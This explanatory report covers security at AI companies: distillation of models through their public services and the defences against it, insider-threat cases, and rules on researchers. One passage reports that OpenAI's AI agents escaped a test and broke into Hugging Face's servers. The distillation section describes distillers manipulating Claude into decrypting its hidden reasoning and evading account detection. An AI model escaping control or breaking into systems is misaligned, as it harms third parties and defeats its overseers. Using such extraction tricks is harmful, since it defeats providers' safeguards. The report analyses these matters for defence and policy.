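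AI companies also face this problem with outside evaluators, who need some of the information that security staff want to restrict. The problem became a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

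The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three researchers said in a letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. The letter also warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

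Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a disclosure rule while doing legitimate safety work. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the breach was serious or the dismissals were proportionate. Neither side has publicly suggested that a foreign service was involved.

The dispute could weaken security as well as safety. Companies rely on employees to report suspicious approaches and admit their own mistakes, and people who fear dismissal may do neither. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers as early as SL2. A company can also reduce the conflict by agreeing in writing, before an investigation begins, what an evaluator may see and which employees may speak to the evaluator. Such an agreement makes violations clear and gives employees who follow it a defence.

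## Copying a model through its public service

Compartmentalization and secure rooms protect what a company keeps internal, but AI companies earn money by selling outsiders access to their models. A rival can use any of the answers it receives to help train its own model, a technique called distillation.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one in training is the student. In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2015, the developer can see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next fragment of text. The teacher might give "doctor" 60%, "physician" 30% and everything else 10%. The developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is the teacher's probability for each fragment and *q* is the student's. From a single example, the student learns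 that both words fit and which is more likely.

A customer of a public service usually sees only the chosen word. The sum then reduces to −log *q* for "doctor", and the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing. Distillers compensate by choosing their questions carefully. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

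The teacher can also score answers that the student writes, and the developer then uses the scores to train the student through reinforcement learning. A third method is to collect the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusions, so that the student learns the steps.

Experiments show that the gain from copying depends heavily on the skill. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The small models copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but barely improved on tasks that their training examples did not cover. Copying worked better in DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A similar model trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 solved 72.6%, fairly close to R1's own 80%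 or so. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could read all its reasoning, whereas outside customers normally can't see all of a model's reasoning.

Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's network design or the engineering that makes it cheap to run, as Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out. The student's developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards, since it learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes refusals.

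AI companies commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built Alpaca and Vicuna, two well-known early models, using material from OpenAI's GPT models. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, so distilling their models without permission can break a contract.

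### The disclosures of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company accused | Exchanges | What it was after | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies that steer round censored subjects | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data traced to particular researchers |
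| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary customer behaviour. But Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying logs. It also had a commercial interest in the accusation and had long supported chip controls.

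Two competitors reported similar activity. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models and used third-party routers to disguise their access. Google's threat researchers described attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The three accounts support one another, although all come from companies that such copying could harm.

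On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation official in a memorandum to federal agencies. He wrote that the government had "information indicating" industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China". He named no companies, as Defense One (2026) noted, and the published quotations contain no technical evidence. He also acknowledged that the copies did not match the full abilities of the originals. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

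Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter dated 10 June. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September contains the most detail. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They also accused Z.AI of extracting billions of fragments of text from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, according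 to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Because the advisory lists models and routes, it is easier to check than the April memorandum, at least for the American companies that hold the logs. The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not claim that it had ordered them.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's or other reporters' requests for comment. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and lacked a legal basis, and that developers everywhere, including American ones, used distillation. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* (The News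 International, 2026) reported that Beijing had countered in July by accusing the United States of distilling Chinese models.

The Fudan article offers an American example, the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not say so. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use, so Cursor had no need to open false accounts or collect the model's answers.

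### Where the defences break

**Identity checks.** Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and it has tightened checks on student, research and start-up accounts, which distillers used most often. Resellers evade these controls by opening accounts elsewhere and selling access to them. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillers' requests mixed among those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closes an account, the network opens another. Stricter checks would raise resellers' costs but also exclude students and small companies that lack the right documents.

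**Rate limits.** Anthropic's figures for the Alibaba campaign imply an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Many programmers send Claude more requests than that, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would make the service useless for many paying customers. The distiller could also respond by opening more accounts.

**Detecting coordinated accounts.** This works better because the pattern across accounts reveals the copying. A request for careful data analysis looks innocent unless hundreds of linked accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Detectors look for such repetition, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Distillers can vary all three, and the September advisory describes systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

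False positives are also a serious problem, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers. It flags 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of the flagged accounts are innocent. A provider can use such a detector to choose which accounts to examine, but can't rely on it alone to decide which to close.

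**Withholding the reasoning.** Anthropic encrypts the record of Claude's reasoning before sending it to customers who build software on its models. Their software must return the record with each new message so that Claude can continue its work. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the server now checks the earlier messages, instructions and tools, and returns an error if any have changed. Some models also reject reasoning records from an unconnected account, which stops distillers from moving their collection to a new account after a ban.

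The check also breaks some legitimate software, because many developers shorten old messages to save money or change the available tools partway through a task. They can choose to drop the reasoning instead of getting an error, but Claude may then have to produce much more text. Anthropic at first applied the rule only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and extended it to every account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Older accounts are still exempt on the earlier models, which gives resellers a reason to seek them out. Distillers can also ask a model to make up the reasoning behind a finished answer. The result may not match what the model did, but it can still be useful for training. Providers can't withhold the final answer, because that is what customers are paying for.

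**Altering answers.** The three agencies suggested that providers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. Secrecy makes it harder for distillers to test ways around the change, but a customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers and has no chance to complain. Anthropic had already had problems with hidden safeguards on Fable 5, which covered what it called "frontier LLM development". It defended them as quick to deploy and unlikely to flag honest users, then apologised in June, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and made them visible. It now openly sends flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and WinBuzzer (2026) reports that these include requests suspected of distillation.

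A distiller blocked by Anthropic can move to OpenAI, so AI companies benefit from telling each other what they discover. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. Sharing helps much less when a reseller uses new addresses or payment cards for each provider than when it reuses the same ones. Resellers and smaller cloud companies also see traffic that the Forum's members never see.

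There is some evidence that the defences are slowing distillers down. Z.AI missed its planned November release of a model called GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, citing one unnamed person. Z.AI did not immediately respond.

### Laws, sanctions and talks

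Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, in which the distiller receives only text, not weights. In the April memorandum, Kratsios promised to warn companies, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that this would frighten China's laboratories. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, President Trump later signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that called for protecting frontier models from distillation and replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security.

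Congress has considered a tougher measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April. The bill would require the government to assess extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

A Just Security article proposes penalising DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in three steps under existing law. The Commerce Department would first put the laboratories on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending them American technology. The president would then use emergency economic powers to stop American cloud companies renting them computing power for training, and to sanction resellers and individual engineers. If that failed, he would block the laboratories' property and dealings under American jurisdiction.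 There is reason to doubt that the first step would work. Commerce listed Z.AI, under its other name, Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping China's military modernisation, but by the agencies' account it was still extracting answers in 2026. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October Washington had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. The November rule on chips in overseas data centres affects distillers indirectly, because they need computing power to train the student model. Diplomacy has produced little. AsiaOne reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

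### Whether distillation is espionage

Those who call it espionage point first to the deception. The accused companies allegedly used false accounts and disguised their location to get something the owner had refused to sell them, and did so millions of times. China's government and armed forces may also benefit. Chinese military researchers have used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems, according to a Reuters review, published by MyJoyOnline, of more than 80 papers and patents. This establishes that military researchers used the technique, but not that the six companies collected answers on the military's behalf.

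Distillers got answers from a service that sells them and did not break into the servers that hold the weights. At least some distillers seem to have paid, since Anthropic identified DeepSeek partly by its shared payment methods. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreigners as "cracking into" American networks, but the passages of the April memorandum quoted elsewhere concern proxy accounts and tricks for getting round a model's restrictions.

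American companies also trained their models on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly taken from pirate libraries. This weakens the industry's moral complaint about copying, but using false accounts to copy a model is still dishonest.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors would have to show that the copied answers were trade secrets, and it is unclear whether answers that a company sends to customers qualify. Charges of unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the accounts were fraudulent, but an American court can do little to a defendant who stays in China.

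It is even harder to establish how much the accused companies gained. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Even in its argument for sanctions, Just Security concedes that outsiders have trouble measuring the improvement.

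If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 fragments of text, the total would be 26 billion, less than 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on that scale cannot replace the first phase of training, but it could matter a great deal in the second, since DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to improve its Qwen student models so much. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek look modest by comparison, though the agencies say DeepSeek also used GPT, Gemini and Grok. A proper test would train the same model with and without the American models' answers, but only the accused companies could run it on their own models.

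On the public evidence, what the six companies allegedly did is closer to fraud than to espionage. The evidence of organised deception is good, but the agencies have not alleged that a Chinese intelligence service requested or received the answers. Staff who check payments and close false accounts will therefore probably stop more distillation than counterintelligence officers will. Those officers could still help by finding out who runs the resellers and whether any of them works for the state.

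## Vetting staff and catching insiders

An insider is someone with authorised access who takes or leaks protected material, knowingly or not. Closing false accounts does not stop insiders, because their accounts are genuine. Foreign intelligence services plant or recruit some insiders. Others act on their own, perhaps to start a rival business, and some help a spy by accident.

Companies try to catch all of them with an insider-threat programme, which combines checks before hiring with controls that last until the employee leaves. The table shows who can do what at each stage in the United States.

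| Stage | What a company may do | What only the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before hiring | Confirm identity, past jobs, references and criminal record | Search secret intelligence files; grant a security clearance |
| Limits on access | Restrict files and rooms according to people's jobs | Classify information, so that leaking it can be a crime |
| Monitoring | Log activity on its own devices and networks | Get a warrant to intercept private calls and messages |
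| Reporting of outside ties | Require staff to disclose second jobs and investments | Require people with clearances to report foreign contacts |
| Investigation | Question staff, search company laptops, suspend or dismiss people | Search homes and compel banks to hand over records |
| Prosecution | Report a crime or sue the thief | Bring criminal charges |

### What a clearance adds

American employers need an applicant's written consent before they buy a background report from an outside firm. A 1988 law bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests, and California prohibits employers from demanding applicants' passwords to personal social media accounts. Employers have much more freedom over their own equipment, and can usually record what staff do on company laptops if they have notified them.

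A US security clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information. A company can't request one for an employee just because its own secrets are valuable. The employee must need it for classified work. Applicants, who normally have to be US citizens, list their foreign relatives, contacts, travel and debts. Investigators check the answers against government records and may interview friends and neighbours. Officials resolve doubts in favour of national security, so they can turn down someone who has done nothing wrong.

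Clearances lower the risk without removing it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. If the NSA requires clearances for cryptography work at AI companies, it will exclude most of the foreign researchers who now do that work.

Companies can give security training to all staff, whatever their citizenship. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes OpenAI briefings on how Russian intelligence tried to entrap American diplomats sexually. Leading laboratories also tell staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them. These habits take little effort and help prevent careless leaks, but they won't stop a determined insider.

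### Applicants with false identities

Constantin reported that Anthropic, which has warned investors about false job applications, expects to receive more of them. An ordinary background check can miss a false applicant because it checks the identity and not the person using it. In July 2024 the American security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had unknowingly hired a North Korean software engineer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check using a real American's stolen identity. The company noticed when he began loading malware onto his new laptop. Many such workers seem to want the salary more than the employer's secrets. North Korea routinely denies accusations of cybercrime.

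An employer can make it much harder to get hired under a false identity by meeting the applicant, comparing the applicant's face with the documents and handing over the laptop in person. These steps don't stop a spy who applies under his own name, with real qualifications and a clean record.

### How Ding copied Google's files

Linwei (Leon) Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software for its AI data centres, so he had permission to open the files he later copied. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of stolen trade secrets, which described the hardware and software used to train AI models rather than the models themselves. They covered the internal design of Google's own AI chips, the systems built from those chips and from graphics chips it bought, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom networking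 card.

Google had guards, cameras, two-step logins and software that monitored certain data transfers. It restricted sensitive files to people whose work related to them, and reduced network access for staff who travelled to China. Since 2018 it had also used an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious behaviour in staff activity and document logs, according to The Korea Daily.

Ding evaded these controls with ordinary office software. From May 2022 he copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. The PDFs did not match the original files, and uploads to a Google service may have looked normal on Google's own network.

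He continued for almost a year and took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. That averages 40 pages a day, far too little to trigger a cap on outgoing data. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that prosecutors called 105 of the documents trade secrets.

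Ding also hid his work for two Chinese companies from Google. In June 2022 the head of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He spent five months in China from October and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and in November he pitched it to investors in Beijing. One Zhisuan document described Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

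Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in California so that he seemed to be at work.

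Google learned of the Beijing pitch on about 29 December, three days after Ding resigned. It did not lock his laptop or search his network history until then. The search found the year of uploads, which Google's systems had recorded but nobody had checked. The delay mattered because Ding copied the stolen files to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The investigator had already interviewed him by then. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

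### Why the espionage convictions fell

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, and in February 2025 expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Both crimes require a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. They differ mainly in whom the thief means to help:

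- **Trade-secret theft** (section 1832 of the federal criminal code) requires an intent to benefit economically someone other than the owner, and an intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer. The maximum is ten years in prison for each count.
- **Economic espionage** (section 1831) requires the thief to intend or know that the crime will benefit a foreign government, a body it substantially owns or controls, or its agent. The maximum is 15 years.

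Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before trial that prosecutors did not have to show Ding had disclosed any secrets. He also accepted that the benefit could be strategic or reputational as well as financial.

Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. They also argued that Google had not protected them properly, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. Even so, a company that opens its files too widely makes them easier to steal and weakens any later prosecution.

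On 20 August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because the evidence of Ding's intent postdated the alleged thefts. Prosecutors had based the theft case on uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 or later. That evidence included a presentation citing Beijing's AI policies and an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. Chhabria found that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government. Prosecutors might have done better by treating the December 2023 download as a separate theft, but they had not put that case to the jury.

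The seven theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller put the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave $25,000. The prison term is short. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to stealing missile-detection technology, got 46 months for a single count, according to the US Department of Justice. Chhabria had described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

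In October the government turned to sanctions, which require a lower standard of proof. It sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in any of the five, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

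### What the Senate bill would change

S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, would make cases like Ding's much easier to prosecute as espionage.

| Provision | Law now | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Section 810 | A "foreign instrumentality" is a body that a foreign government substantially owns or controls | Adds any body domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Section 811(a) | The thief must intend or know that the crime will benefit a foreign state | "Any advantage" to that state is enough, and so is any disadvantage to the United States |
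| Section 811(b) | Reaches conduct abroad if the offender is American or part of the crime took place in the United States | Also reaches it if the victim is American, or if the crime used US financial systems |
| Section 811(c) | No separate crime of sending a trade secret abroad | Up to five years in prison for knowingly doing so without authorisation |
| Section 811(d) | No specific crime of soliciting these thefts | Up to ten years for trying to persuade someone to commit one |

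Section 810 would have removed the main obstacle in Ding's case. When Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Under the bill, helping a Shanghai company would be enough. Ding's lawyers could still have argued that Zhisuan had no domicile while he was uploading the files, because he was still setting it up. The change could not apply to him retroactively.

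There is a reasonable case for section 810, because Beijing has far more power over private companies than most governments do, and outsiders can seldom trace what a company hands over. But as worded, it would also cover the Shanghai subsidiary of an American carmaker, and an espionage conviction would no longer mean that anyone had intended to help a state. Section 811(c) is broader still, because prosecutors would not need to prove an intent to benefit or harm anybody. An engineer who knowingly broke company rules by emailing herself a secret design while in London could be guilty. The solicitation offence in section 811(d) is easier to defend because it targets recruiters, whom counterintelligence officers most want to stop.

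### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) identifies the suspect as Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. He was not authorized to enter the room, where people often discussed unpublished research and strategy.

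ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera, but that cameras nearby had recorded Alfozan close to it about half a dozen times that month. OpenAI added a camera, which filmed him checking behind the television, according to the FBI. He had also used an office software tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and had left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder in another room. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The article adds that OpenAI had no indication he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

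Alfozan faces a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and they do not explain in their complaint what he wanted the recordings for.

Officials nevertheless presented the case as a foreign threat from the day they announced it, and prosecutors cited his Saudi connections when they argued against bail. They said an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for an AI initiative and had written in May, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" The Saudi consulate had also offered to help fund his release, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Prosecutors also said that the Saudi government had first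 paid for his wife's ticket home and that a member of the Saudi military had rebooked her. The defence replied that this man was her brother-in-law and that she left because of visa problems, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

A job offer and consular help are consistent with espionage, but also with a government that wants its engineers back and helps citizens in trouble. A jury convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi Arabia, which is a precedent for suspicion but not evidence about Alfozan. In November his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was over. The judge, who had earlier held Alfozan as a flight risk, ordered his release on a $1 million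 bond on 24 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

### When the doubt concerns the chief executive

Insider programmes assume that somebody senior can act on a warning, which is harder when the warning is about the organisation's leader. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including his relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks later. The board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

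Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he had fallen short of company standards, but both he and Beijing reject the allegation about her, PBS News reported. *Newsweek* reported that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, although lawmakers signalled that they would keep investigating.

People with clearances must report close foreign contacts, and officials can suspend their access while investigating a doubt, without proving that anyone is a spy. The head of a contractor that handles classified work normally needs a clearance, but the head of a mainly commercial company does not, even if its chips matter more to national security than most classified projects do. Deciding how to handle doubts about that executive falls to a board that answers to shareholders and knows only as much about the intelligence as the government chooses to share.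 Boards could at least require chief executives to report close foreign contacts to a director whose job does not depend on the chief executive.

### Four agents and a hundred innocent people

Because foreign agents are rare, screening all staff can flag many more innocent people than agents. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, including five foreign agents, and uses a check that catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The check would flag four agents and about 100 of the 4,995 innocent staff. Fewer than 4% of those flagged would be agents, and the fifth agent would have a clean result.

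The company could then look more closely at the people it flagged. If a discreet review takes 20 hours per person, one investigator could review all 104 in about a year. A second check that was equally accurate and fully independent would leave about three agents and two innocent people flagged. Real checks are not fully independent, because a relative abroad or a large debt may count against someone in both.

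Dismissing everyone the first check flagged would be indefensible. According to the American Institute of Physics, the University of Tennessee fired Professor Anming Hu after his arrest under the China Initiative. A judge later acquitted him.

Screening by nationality does far worse than the check in the example. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees are citizens of the country that worries the company most, and four of the five agents are among them. Flagging all 1,000 catches the same four agents but also 996 innocent people, so only one flagged person in 250 is an agent. That proportion would fall further if the foreign service learned of the rule and used fewer of its own citizens.

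It is also largely illegal. American law bans discrimination by national origin, and usually stops employers from preferring citizens to permanent residents or refugees unless a law or government contract requires it. Britain's Equality Act covers nationality explicitly. Both countries make some exceptions for national security.

Nationality can matter, since a government can threaten an employee's relatives at home. That is a reason to offer such employees confidential help, which they are less likely to ask for if their employer already treats them as suspects. Judge Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He let the case proceed anyway, and the evidence of theft was strong. The warning signs were the copying, the undisclosed companies and the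 borrowed badge, which Google could have looked for in any employee.

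## Rules on where AI researchers may work and travel

An American employer usually can't reject an engineer because of nationality, but the government can refuse the same engineer a visa. Governments also decide who may see controlled technology and which foreign payments a scientist must declare. Some governments also decide whether an expert may take a job abroad or leave the country.

Rules for people are harder to design than rules for files and chips. A company still has its weights after a thief copies them, but a researcher who resigns takes her knowledge and future discoveries with her, even if she breaks no law. She also has legal rights and other job offers, and she can leave a country that makes her life difficult enough. Rules meant to keep knowledge in a country can therefore lead researchers to take it abroad.

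### Vetting before entry

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers to obtain a government certificate before they work on sensitive subjects, though some nationalities are exempt. Sensitive subjects are those that could help someone develop advanced conventional military technology, weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them, according to the University of Bath's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*.

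The scheme has a large gap for AI. According to the Foreign Office's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, it applies to employers only if they also hold a licence to sponsor foreign students. These employers are mostly universities. A Chinese engineer may need a certificate for a university post in London but not for a job at a nearby commercial AI laboratory, even though the laboratory's secrets are probably worth more.

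The United States relies more on visa decisions. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred entry to graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces.

Seth (2026) reports in *‘China Initiative 2.0’* that scrutiny had risen again by June 2026. The title refers to the prosecution programme that the Justice Department ended in 2022. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who later defended the MIT engineer Gang Chen, said the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He also said most investigations had not led to charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Fisher said officials now preferred civil suits, visa revocations and questioning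 at the border, which he considered quieter and more effective. These methods leave less of a public record than a criminal trial, so outsiders will find it harder to count the mistakes.

### Disclosure to foreigners, and disclosure by scientists

Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is called a "deemed export" and may need the same licence as sending it to that person's home country. Permanent residents and refugees are exempt, so the rule mainly affects people on temporary visas. It applies only to controlled technology, and the Commerce Department has repealed the rule that would have controlled closed model weights.

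The June 2026 order against Anthropic went much further by covering the company's non-citizen employees. A laboratory permanently under such an order would have to replace many of its researchers or keep them away from its best work.

Scientists who apply for US federal grants must disclose foreign posts and funding, and a 2022 law bars them from foreign talent programmes that it classes as "malign". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities about undisclosed foreign support in August 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known investigations covered 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% involved China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, but criminal investigations were rare. These rules are conditions of federal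 funding, so they don't apply to an engineer at a company that takes no grants. When the Google engineer Leon Ding worked for Chinese start-ups without disclosing it, Google's own policies applied instead.

### Bans on recruiting

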